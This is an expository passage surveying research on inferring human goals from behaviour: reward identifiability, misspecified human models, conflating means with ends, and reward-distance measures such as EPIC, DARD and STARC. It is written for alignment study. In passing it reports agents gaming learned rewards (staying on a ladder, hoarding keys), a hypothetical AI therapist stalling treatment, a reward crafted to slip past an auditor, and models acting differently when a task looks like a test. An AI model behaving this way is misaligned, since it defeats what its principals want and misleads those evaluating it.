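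Occam's razor doesn't rule out the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. One short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, turns any pair that fits into the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a program that already contains the policy needs only a few more lines to produce either of the last two explanations in the table, so those explanations are close to the simplest possible. Reversing a sensible pair, as the second explanation does, also adds almost nothing to its length. Counting the program's running time as well as its length still doesn't single out the sensible pair.

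Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how large each of the person's mistakes is. Anchoring, for example, is the effect of an irrelevant number on how much people will pay, and one experiment found it stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include the size of the effect for each. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, so some of this information can't come from the policy. This part of the argument is a conjecture, which they support with examples and the failure of past attempts to find a simple rule.

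### Testing the argument

One objection is that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain a system's history with laws and starting conditions. They could instead propose an absurd law that ignores the starting conditions and lists everything that happened. By Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning, this law would be nearly as simple as the best explanation, yet nobody concludes that physicists can't discover laws.

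The objection weakens the conjecture. If the sensible planner and reward are the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, as good laws seem to be for physical events, they are at least as simple as the absurd pairs. But a tie is still a problem for anyone inferring goals. A physicist who only wants predictions can use either of two theories that predict the same history. An analyst wants to separate the reward from the planner, discard the person's mistakes and give the reward to a machine that doesn't make them, so two pairs that predict the same behaviour can lead to opposite results.

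The reversed pair is the hardest to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. A strict preference for simplicity would favour the pair that takes fewer symbols to write, but which pair is shorter could depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that some languages would make their theorem false, and that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

Their own solution is to add what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. They argue that people must already share such assumptions, because we constantly judge one another's motives and mistakes, and often agree. Even a weak assumption, such as that people rarely pick the worst option when a choice is easy, makes the reversed pair implausible. But it doesn't determine how strongly anchoring affects someone's choice of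 chocolate. Researchers have tried to learn people's biases from data instead, but *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites a study that found this difficult without prior knowledge.

Looking inside an agent may also help, because opposite goals can lead to the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and be judging her chances from her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be judging from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but either would explain the call.

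If Alice were a computer program, an analyst could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards and called when her chances were good, or estimated them from Bob's manner and called when they were poor. This works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest. The problem is harder with neural networks, because their activations don't have names. In everyday life we would watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. That would probably show which explanation is right, but only because we assume she isn't trying to defeat her own aims.

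### How accurate the model has to be

Nobody has a perfect model of human choice, so it matters how quickly the inferred goal deteriorates as the model gets worse. The assumption of perfect choice tolerates no error, but Skalse and Abate find that the softmax model still ranks policies correctly if the analyst is wrong only about the amount of noise. An analyst who thinks the delivery principal chooses twice as carefully as they really do will infer weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which rank every route correctly. Any other kind of error can change the ranking. If the analyst only needs to know which policies are best, any pattern of mistakes by the chooser is harmless as long as they take the best actions most often.

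Small errors about the discount factor or the probabilities of outcomes can again make the inferred goals badly wrong in the worst case. So can small errors in the observed behaviour, though the proof of this depends on agents that are almost indifferent to everything. For example, a robot with tiny positive weights and one with tiny negative weights both choose nearly at random, although they have opposite goals. Skalse and Abate think such rewards are unlikely in practice and suggest ruling them out by requiring rewards to have a minimum size.

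Hong and colleagues also begin with a negative result. When actions vary continuously, an analyst's model can be arbitrarily close to a person's real behaviour and still lead the analyst to infer a badly wrong reward. In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants to know whether they prefer high or low numbers. The person prefers low ones but greatly overvalues a tiny range around 1. The analyst sees them choose 1 and concludes that they prefer high numbers. The example is contrived because the person's bias has to affect exactly the actions in the data.

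Under two conditions, Hong and colleagues prove a more hopeful result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) · D.

*D* measures how much the person's real behaviour differs from the model's predictions, and *c* measures how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best value. If *D* shrinks, the limit on the error shrinks in proportion. The first condition is that only one reward fits best. The second is roughly that a person who already prefers an option still prefers it when it becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found a simple maze where this fails, because moving up is best when a certain reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

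They also give an upper limit on *D* for a person who is more short-sighted than the model assumes, but it is very loose. With five possible actions, rewards no larger than 1, a real discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.98, the limit is 400. Even a model that gave only a 1 per cent chance to actions the person always took would have a *D* of 4.6. The formula guarantees that the error disappears as the model becomes perfect, but gives little indication of how large the error is before then.

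The experiments are more encouraging. In small mazes and in Lunar Lander, errors in the inferred reward grew gradually as simulated agents became more short-sighted or held more mistaken beliefs about movement. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then used models that mixed this imitation with a near-perfect pilot to infer where the landing pad was. Models containing more of the imitation were more accurate. But the test also used the imitation in place of the real players, and the goal to be inferred was a single number.

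This helps explain why the two sets of results about discounting seem to conflict. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including shaped ones. Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which excludes shaped alternatives. Their guarantee also covers only the distance between two sets of reward parameters, and they acknowledge that in some environments small differences in reward lead to large differences in results.

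### Known biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated belief in their control over events. An analyst who treated these people as merely noisy, using a softmax model, sometimes did worse than one who ignored their behaviour and kept the prior. In one maze, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to take account of a larger one. An analyst using the softmax model would infer that the person values the two rewards about equally.

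An analyst who knew the type of bias often inferred goals much better, even if they were wrong about its strength. When modelled correctly, some biases even revealed more about a person's goals than perfect rationality would have. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with four possible sets of priorities. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their priorities, so the analyst could do little better than guess and typically gave the true priorities a probability of 0.25. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake, and the typical probability rose to 0.5. All the biases were simulated, and real people have several at once.

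*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a similar idea to human ratings of language models. Its method gives less weight to comparisons in which bias seems likely, whereas ordinary methods treat every rating as equally noisy. Deciding what counts as bias still requires another normative assumption.

### Options the chooser never considered

An analyst can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice, though a cheaper, larger packet is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

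Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of mismatch between the options a person had and the ones a robot assumed they had. Some were harmless on average. If the person would make the same choice from either set of options, the harm from assuming too few options cancels the benefit from assuming too many. The worst results came when the best option was one the robot wrongly assumed the person had, and the robot also left out some of the person's real options. In that case the loss averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7, compared with an average of 0.23 or less for the two most similar kinds of mismatch.

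The person's choice can then be the worst of the options the robot believes they had. In one case, the person had only two paths available, both long and full of lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot believed that shorter and safer paths were available, so it inferred that the person preferred long paths through lava.

This kind of mistake can also hide a divergence. Suppose the delivery principal has never heard of route B and takes D, which their weights favour among the other three routes. An analyst who assumes the principal knew about all four will infer a distance weight below 2.5, although it is 3. Robot 2, which has B on its map and a distance weight of 2, also takes D. The analyst will report that the two agree, and the disagreement will appear only when the principal learns about B.

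### One model for a person and a machine

An advantage of inferring goals from behaviour is that the same procedure can be applied to people and AI agents, but it will misread them differently if they make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose an analyst asks people and a robot to choose between saving some minutes today and servicing the robot's brakes, which pays off in two months. The analyst finds how many minutes would make each of them indifferent between the options, and assumes that they all discount future benefits by a factor of 0.9 a month.

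| Chooser | Real worth of the service, in minutes | Real monthly factor | Indifferent at | Worth the analyst infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 10 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 10 |
| First person | 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Second person | 32.4 | 0.5 | 8.1 | 10 |

The first person values the service exactly as much as the robot does, but the analyst raises a false alarm, reporting that the robot values it more than three times as much. The second person values it more than three times as much as the robot does, but the analyst reports that they agree.

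The errors would matter less if both parties had the same bias. An analyst comparing the two people would underestimate both values by the same proportion and still get their ratio right. Even Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation would not distort the comparison if the analyst applied it to both parties, because reversing every weight preserves the size of the differences between them. Applying it to only one would make parties who agree completely appear completely opposed. There is little reason to expect a person and a trained network to share biases, so the errors are unlikely to cancel when an analyst compares them.

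Varying the delay would expose the problem. If the service paid off after one month, the robot would be indifferent at 9 minutes and the second person at 16.2. An analyst who assumed only that each chooser had some constant monthly discount factor could then recover every number in the table. However, people may not discount at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, fits people better.

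Suppose the service is worth 10 to someone now, 5 with one month's delay and 3.3 with two. Fitting a constant discount factor to the two delayed values gives an estimate of 7.5 for its worth now. This is too low, but much closer to 10 than the 4.1 the analyst would get by assuming a factor of 0.9. The result fits Chan and colleagues' finding that a roughly correct model of a bias is often much better than none.

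Even with a more accurate curve, the analyst still wouldn't know whether short-sightedness is a mistake or part of what the person wants. Suppose the choice is between 15 minutes today and the service in two months. The second person takes the minutes, and so does the robot. If the person regards their impatience as a weakness, they may want the robot to be patient on their behalf. With the robot's factor of 0.9, the service would be worth 26 minutes to them, so the robot made the wrong choice. If they care less about the future, it made the right one. Yamin and colleagues asked models for their beliefs separately from their decisions, and an analyst could likewise ask this person whether they want the robot to share their impatience.

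## Can ends be told from means?

Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns what she likes by watching what she chooses. One evening she chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. But if she dislikes the taste and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

An assistant that wrongly records vegetables as an end will still rank the two dishes as Alice does, so comparing their rankings will show no divergence. Alice and the assistant will disagree only when healthy ice cream goes on sale and the assistant keeps serving vegetables.

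### A reward mixed with value

An end earns reward, whereas a means has value because of the reward that is likely to follow. Marklund and colleagues say that a stand-in reward function r̂ conflates the two if it is a mixture of them:

c · r̂ + k = (1 − β) · r + β · V,

where r is the person's true reward, V is the value of each situation under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation, which is above 0 and at most 1. The numbers c (which must be positive) and k only change the scale and the zero point, so they don't affect which policy is best.

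Conflation and potential shaping both reward the agent for getting closer to what the person wants. Potential shaping subtracts that reward when the agent moves on, but conflation doesn't, so even a little conflation may do harm.

Marklund and colleagues show the danger with a three-state example, which a delivery robot can illustrate. At the depot, the robot gets no reward, and each attempt to get a parcel succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the loading bay, which is a means to the end of reaching the customer's door. Each step at the bay gives a reward of −1, and the robot can stay there or move on to the door. The door gives a reward of M and sends the robot back to the depot.

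Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. A robot that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps at the depot, one in the bay and one at the door. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or about 0.97 a step, which is the best possible average. A robot that stays in the bay for good loses one point a step, which is the worst.

Starting in the bay instead of the depot saves 100 steps of waiting, each worth 0.97, so the bay's value is about 97 higher than the depot's. The door's value is about 99 higher than the depot's. The bay is therefore almost as valuable as the door, even though the bay's reward is negative. With the depot's value set at zero, mixing in a little value has these effects.

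| Degree of conflation | Mixed reward per step, delivering | Mixed reward per step, staying in the bay | True reward per step of the policy that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | −1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.94 | −1.00 |

At 3 per cent, a robot that maximises the mixed reward picks up one parcel and stays in the loading bay with it forever.

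Marklund and colleagues prove that any degree of conflation, however small, can make the best policy under the mixed reward the worst policy under the true one. This happens when the end is rewarding enough and the chance of leaving the depot is low enough. Their proof uses conservative thresholds. For 3 per cent conflation, it requires a delivery worth more than 10,000, although 100 was enough here.

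### Learning the wrong thing from choices

Designers sometimes reward progress on purpose, because frequent rewards speed up learning. A reward function learned from people's choices can also reward progress by accident. In the usual method, a person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and the program explains the choice by the rewards earned within each clip. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a robot looking for treasure on a grid. If neither clip reaches the treasure, the method implies that the person has no preference, but people would probably choose the clip in which the robot gets closer.

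Suppose people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the place where it ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps that begin in the same place, and unlimited data links every situation, the usual method recovers value instead of reward, up to a constant. The reward at the shared starting point cancels out, so only the difference in value influences the choice.

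In the delivery example, people would almost always prefer a step into the loading bay to another failed attempt at the depot. The program would conclude that the bay is worth 97 more than the depot, when the bay's real reward is 1 less. A robot trained on that estimate would stay in the bay whenever a delivery was worth more than about 1.01. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment with longer clips too, but their theorem about learned rewards covers only single steps.

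An environment is dangerous in this way when the agent can't collect the large reward often and can stay as long as it likes somewhere that is valuable but earns less than the average. The amount of conflation needed to trap the robot depends on the delay. About 13 per cent is enough if the wait at the depot averages 15 steps and a delivery earns 20, but no amount is enough if the robot gets a parcel at the first attempt every time.

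The video game Montezuma's Revenge has both features. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients begin by resisting a compulsion for about a minute, and a cured patient stops coming. A therapist that earned reward for each short success might repeat the easy exercise indefinitely.

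In the last example, the person wants the agent to shut down, so steps towards shutting down have value. An agent that earns reward for those steps has a reason to keep taking them and never finish. This differs from the familiar worry that an agent will avoid being switched off because staying on is a means to almost any end.

These last two cases are hypothetical, and the theorems about misalignment apply only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work. Their definition also requires a learned reward to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They doubt that this is often true of real learned rewards, but they have no better definition yet.

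### Fitting reward and value separately

If people choose by reward plus expected value, a program can try to learn both. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give each clip the score

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T),

where s_T is the situation at the end and V is whatever the *person* expects to follow from it, rightly or wrongly. They assume that some reward function expresses the person's long-run preferences, and that the person judges a clip by imagining how it would continue. They prove that any r and V that fit all the person's preferences between clips must include an r that ranks long-run futures as the person does.

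In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a grid of 25 squares. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so valued every corner highly. The two made different choices, but the program recovered the same reward function from both. Even for this small grid, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

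Learning was faster when both clips ended on the same square, because then the person's expectations about what came next cancelled out. But the starting squares need to vary, because if two clips share both their start and their end, potential shaping adds the same amount to each and comparing them can't reveal it.

The simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes. Marklund and Van Roy show that the method can recover the wrong goals if real people instead judge each step against the best step they believe was available, and their beliefs are wrong. The method also assumes that reward depends on things the analyst can observe, but Van Roy notes that people may divide up a situation quite differently in their own minds. Separating ends from means imperfectly may not be safe, because conflating them even slightly can be enough to do harm.

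### Finding subtasks in demonstrations

Even a perfect separation of reward from value doesn't show which means serves which end. Some methods divide behaviour into parts to recover more of this structure. *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of surgical stitching, where the final concern is the size of the scar, but a robot learns more easily if it is rewarded for each even stitch.

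HIRL, short for hierarchical inverse reinforcement learning, looks for transitions in a demonstration, where the pattern of motion changes. Between transitions, one linear equation roughly predicts the next position from the current one, and after each transition a different equation applies. HIRL groups transitions at similar places and times across demonstrations and treats each group as a subgoal. It then adds a record of the subgoals already reached to its description of the situation and runs maximum-entropy IRL on the result.

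The record matters because the right move can depend on what the agent has already done. In one test, an agent had to visit two squares in order, passing through a narrow gap between them. The right direction to take in the gap depended on whether the agent had already reached the first square.

From five demonstrations of parallel parking, HIRL found two intermediate goals, which corresponded to positioning the car and turning it correctly before reversing. After 1,250 practice runs, an agent trained with these subgoals parked successfully 93 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the baseline. When the agent couldn't observe its own speed, the success rates after 2,000 runs were 86 per cent with subgoals and less than 10 per cent for the baseline. But in a maze with only one path, subgoals slowed learning by 60 per cent.

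These results show that the subgoals were useful to a learner, but not that the demonstrator had them in mind. If a driver braked for the same speed bump on every trip, HIRL would probably place a subgoal at the bump. HIRL also rewards subgoals by design, so reading its reward function as a list of ends would be the mistake that Marklund and colleagues warn about. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) identifies the subgoal from the actions within each segment and infers which constraints apply, but it still works from the form of the behaviour.

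### Choosing among ready-made routines

People rarely plan every movement. Someone crossing a city chooses between walking, a taxi and the bus, and may never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be quickest. Cundy and Filan (2018) warn in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an analyst who ignores this could conclude from a taxi ride that the person likes sitting in taxis.

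They model the ready-made routines as options, a standard idea in reinforcement learning. An option consists of a policy, a rule for where it can start and a rule for when it stops (*Discovering Temporal Structure*, 2025). In Cundy and Filan's model, a person chooses among options and single actions by the softmax rule. The analyst sees only the actions, so the program adds up the probabilities of all the option sequences that could have produced them. It then infers a reward function by Bayesian IRL.

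The test used a simulated taxi driver in a grid of 25 squares. The driver lost 1 point for each move, though it could enter up to five of the squares without losing a point, and gained 20 points for delivering a passenger. It had routines for reaching places near the usual stops, but not the stops themselves, so it could reach a stop by following a routine to a nearby place and then moving on from there.

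Suppose such a routine lowers a trip's reward by 2 points. Under the softmax rule at α = 1, a driver choosing between the direct route and the detour would take the detour 12 per cent of the time. A false explanation is that two squares on the detour carry no penalty, which would make the rewards equal and lead the driver to take the detour half the time. One detour therefore favours the false explanation by about 4 to 1, and five favour it by about 1,300 to 1. Cundy and Filan found the same pattern. Given more trips, ordinary Bayesian IRL assigned the true reward a lower probability, while the program that modelled the routines still assigned it a high one.

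The program also did well when it had to infer the driver's routines, choosing up to three from 16 candidates, each a trip to a particular square. After five trips, it gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, while ordinary Bayesian IRL gave it less than 0.03. But the simulated driver made choices in the way the program assumed, so this was close to a best case.

A test on real people showed a smaller gain. In the online game Wikispeedia, players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The program had to tell a player's real target from another page equally far away. Adding routines for reaching popular pages, such as "United States", raised its average accuracy from 62 to 66 per cent. About 150 routines fitted the data best. Cundy and Filan took these from the most visited pages because their method for inferring unknown routines would not scale to so many.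 The number of sequences of routines that could explain a path grows exponentially.

### Routines and reasons

A program could break behaviour into a hierarchy of routines without recovering the hierarchy of reasons, which describes what each routine is for. For example, if Alice makes dinner by buying, chopping and steaming vegetables, a program could identify all three steps without determining whether she likes the taste.

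Cundy and Filan's taxi experiment leaves the same question open. They suggest that the free squares could be streets with little traffic or streets the driver enjoys. Driving along quiet streets would be a means of saving time or effort, while driving along enjoyable ones would be an end. Their program could identify every free square correctly without showing whether the driver used it as a means or an end. If the city built a faster road, a driver who was avoiding traffic would switch to it, but one who enjoyed the old streets might not.

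Confusing the two hierarchies can also produce false alarms. A delivery robot that calculates every route from scratch doesn't need its principal's habits, so their routines will look very different to an analyst, even if their goals are exactly the same. Knowing the person's routines still helps the analyst discount detours that come from habit before asking what the person wanted.

### Breaking the link between means and end

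To find out whether something is a means, an analyst can change the situation so that it no longer leads to the supposed end, and see whether the agent still pursues it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by giving the key-collecting agent more keys than boxes. The agent tended to gather every key before opening the last box, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held.

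*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives another version of the test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed to follow from it. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would not light the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car is only a side effect.

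Means count as intended under this definition, so passing the test once doesn't make something an end. Guaranteeing each outcome in turn can show which is the means and which is the end. A robot that fetches beans to make coffee will stop fetching them if the coffee is certain to appear, but will still make the coffee if the beans are certain to appear.

Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model. They told it to make a user say "banana" and explained that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey". In a simpler version of the test, it stopped steering when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple.

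The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 wanted the user to learn how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was about, or changed how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm. They prove that the behavioural test matches an agent's real intentions if the agent responds optimally to every change and alters its behaviour only when it gains from doing so. In practice, the analyst's picture of cause and effect must also match the agent's.

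An agent that keeps pursuing a means after it stops being useful may have come to treat it as an end, or may not have noticed the change. Either could explain why GPT-OSS-20B picked up keys on grids with no door. Repeating the test after the agent has had a chance to learn about the change would help distinguish the two explanations.

Mixed motives cause a different error. Suppose Alice gives ice cream 5 points for taste, and vegetables 3 for taste and 4 for health. She chooses vegetables by 7 to 5. If vegetables stopped being healthy, she would switch to ice cream, and an analyst might conclude that she gets no pleasure from them. Gradually reducing the health benefit would reveal more, because she would switch only when it fell below 2 points.

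These tests are easy to run on an agent in a simulator, because researchers can remove the door, add spare keys and run the same level thousands of times. They still have to guess which end a means might serve, and build a situation in which it no longer serves that end. Language models that use real software are harder to test. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) compares matched versions of tasks in seven simulated computer environments, and finds that models' behaviour depends on whether an action is useful for the task. But the behaviour it tests for is rare, and a model may act differently when a task looks like a test.

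With a person, an analyst can seldom actually break the link between a means and its end. For example, an analyst can't make vegetables unhealthy to see whether Alice still eats them. Sometimes circumstances break the link, as when a driver keeps to quiet streets on a day when the whole city is empty, but even then the person may be following an old routine. Otherwise the analyst has to describe the change and rely on what the person says they would do, which goes a step further than asking why something matters. Comparing clips that end in the same situation works similarly, because it removes the influence of what the person expects to happen next.

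The delivery principal, for example, could say whether they would still want the robot to keep away from people if its brakes were so good that it could never hit anyone. If they say no, they wanted distance only as a means of preventing collisions. A robot that treats distance as an end will keep taking long detours even after it gets those brakes.

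## How far apart are two sets of goals?

Suppose a principal learns that their delivery robot gives distance from people a weight of 2 instead of 3. They can't judge how serious the difference is by subtracting the weights. Multiplying every weight by ten makes the numbers look far apart without changing any of the robot's choices. Tiny positive weights also look almost the same as tiny negative ones, even though they express opposite goals.

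The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding 100 to every route's score changes no choice. Potential shaping moves reward between steps, again without changing which policy is best. A useful measure of distance has to ignore all of these differences and still detect real disagreements.

An analyst could instead train an agent on each reward function and compare what the agents do. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this can miss differences between the functions. If a user ranks three outcomes A, B, C and an agent has learned the ranking A, C, B, both will choose A. If A becomes unavailable, the agent will choose C, the user's least favourite. Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward, which makes a good reward function look bad.

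### Removing the shaping

Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares two reward functions without training an agent. It begins by replacing the reward for each move from situation *s* to *s*′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γ · m(s′) − m(s) − γ · m₀,

where γ is the discount factor, m(s) is the average reward for moves that start in *s*, and m₀ is the average for moves that start anywhere. The averages cover random actions and random destinations. Shaping that raises the reward for reaching a place also lowers the average reward for leaving it, so the two effects cancel.

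The path from a start through a middle point to an end shows how this works. With a discount factor of 0.9, the original reward function gave 0 for the first step and 10 for the second, and the shaped one gave 7.2 and 2. If all other moves among the three places earn nothing under the original, EPIC adjusts the reward for the first step as follows.

| | Original | Shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for moving from start to middle | 0 | 7.20 |
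| Add 0.9 × average reward for leaving the middle | +3.00 | −2.04 |
| Subtract average reward for leaving the start | 0 | −2.40 |
| Subtract 0.9 × average reward for all moves | −1.00 | −0.76 |
| Adjusted reward | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The second step comes out at 5.67 under both reward functions, so EPIC correctly finds no difference between them.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards over a sample of moves, and converts it to a distance:

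D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Correlation does not depend on the rewards' scale or zero point. The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

### The delivery robots

A single choice of route has no later steps, so there is no shaping to remove and the distance depends only on the correlation. The principal scores routes A, B and C at 6, 11 and 9, which differ from their average by −2.67, 2.33 and 0.33. Robot 2 scores them at 6, 8 and 7, which differ from their average by −1, 1 and 0. The correlation is 0.993, which gives a distance of 0.06.

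| Distance from the principal | Routes A, B and C | Routes A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Robot 2 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

Adding route D makes Robot 2's distance about five times as large, although nobody's weights have changed. It brings Robot 1 closer to the principal, because the two agree that D is better than A and C. The result therefore depends on which cases the analyst includes and how much each one counts.

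Two robots' goals can also be equally far from the principal's and still lead to different choices. A robot that cared only about keeping its distance from people would score the four routes at 0, 3, 2 and 1. Its goals would be exactly as far from the principal's as Robot 2's are, at 0.29. But it would take the principal's favourite route, B, while Robot 2 takes D. This can happen because a correlation gives no extra weight to disagreements about the best option.

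### Choosing the cases

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze, where an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. They measured how far several learned reward functions were from the true one, using the moves of an agent that wandered at random. Agents trained on two of the learned functions, with distances of 0.04 and 0.07, did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, but agents trained on two others, with distances of 0.57 and 0.78, did badly. The results were similar in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

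They also designed a reward function to defeat the measure. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gave a higher reward than the goal did. Agents trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.02 over the random agent's moves. It was practically zero over the moves of an expert, who never went near the spot, so an auditor who sampled only good behaviour would have missed the problem. Over a mixture of both agents' moves, the distance was 0.40.

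EPIC's guarantee depends on the sample in the same way. If someone follows the best policy for the wrong reward function, the loss by the right one is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the right reward and K measures how well the sample covers the moves that the two best policies make. If either policy makes a move that the sample omits, no value of K is large enough and the guarantee disappears. Even with full coverage it can be very loose. For Robot 2 and the four routes, the limit is more than 160 points, while the principal actually loses 1.

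### Keeping to possible moves

EPIC calculates its averages using rewards for moves between every pair of situations, including impossible moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function wasn't trained on anything like this, so the reward it assigns is likely to be arbitrary.

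DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) uses a model of the environment to choose the destinations, averaging over places that the agent could reach, or nearly reach, from where it is. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

In one test, an agent had to cross a scene full of bouncing balls. A reward function learned from numerical scores trained agents at least as well as the true reward did. EPIC measured the distance between the two rewards as 0.69, which would suggest that they were almost unrelated, while DARD measured it as 0.03. In another test, with a simulated robot arm, agents earned 82 points after training on a reward learned from scores and 33 after training on one learned from comparisons. EPIC placed the reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182). DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 barely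 reflected how much worse the reward learned from comparisons was.

DARD needs an accurate model of the environment. It becomes unreliable when all nearby moves earn almost the same reward, because it then measures mostly noise. Wulfe and colleagues don't prove any limit on the loss.

### Standardise, normalise, measure

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for Standardised Reward Comparison, describes a family of distances between reward functions. To compute each one, the analyst standardises each reward function, divides it by its size, and measures the distance between the results.

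Standardising has to remove shaping and also S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action. One way to do this is to replace the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* with the average, over the situations S′ that may follow, of

R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γ · V(S′),

where V is the value of each situation under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. If a shortcut is equally likely to lead to either door of a building, the robot that earns 4 at both doors and the one that earns 8 at the front and nothing at the back get the same average, so STARC treats them as equivalent.

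For a single choice among the four routes, V is just the average score.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal, standardised | −3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Principal, divided by size | −0.80 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Robot 2, standardised | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Robot 2, divided by size | −0.67 | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0.67 |

The straight-line distance between the two normalised rows is 0.57, which is twice the EPIC distance. In longer tasks, the two methods can give distances that differ by more than a constant factor.

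STARC has stronger guarantees. Suppose an agent switches to a new policy that it likes at least as much as the old one. Skalse and colleagues prove that the principal's loss, as a share of the gap between the principal's best and worst possible results, is at most a fixed multiple of the STARC distance. They also prove a lower limit on the largest such loss, so a large distance means that the agent would accept some switch that causes the principal a large loss. The distance is zero exactly when both parties rank all policies the same way.

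These guarantees also cover policies other than the agent's favourite. Robot 2's choice of D lowers the principal's score by 1 point, on a range of 5. But Robot 2 would also accept, in place of B, a gamble that gives D two times out of three and A otherwise, since both are worth 8 to it. The principal values that gamble at 8.67 and B at 11, so it would lose 2.33 points from the switch, or 47 per cent of the range.

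EPIC's upper limit grows with the size of the reward rather than with how much the choice matters. Adding 1,000 to every route's score would make the limit much larger without changing any choice. EPIC also has no lower limit, because its distance can be above zero for two reward functions that rank every policy identically.

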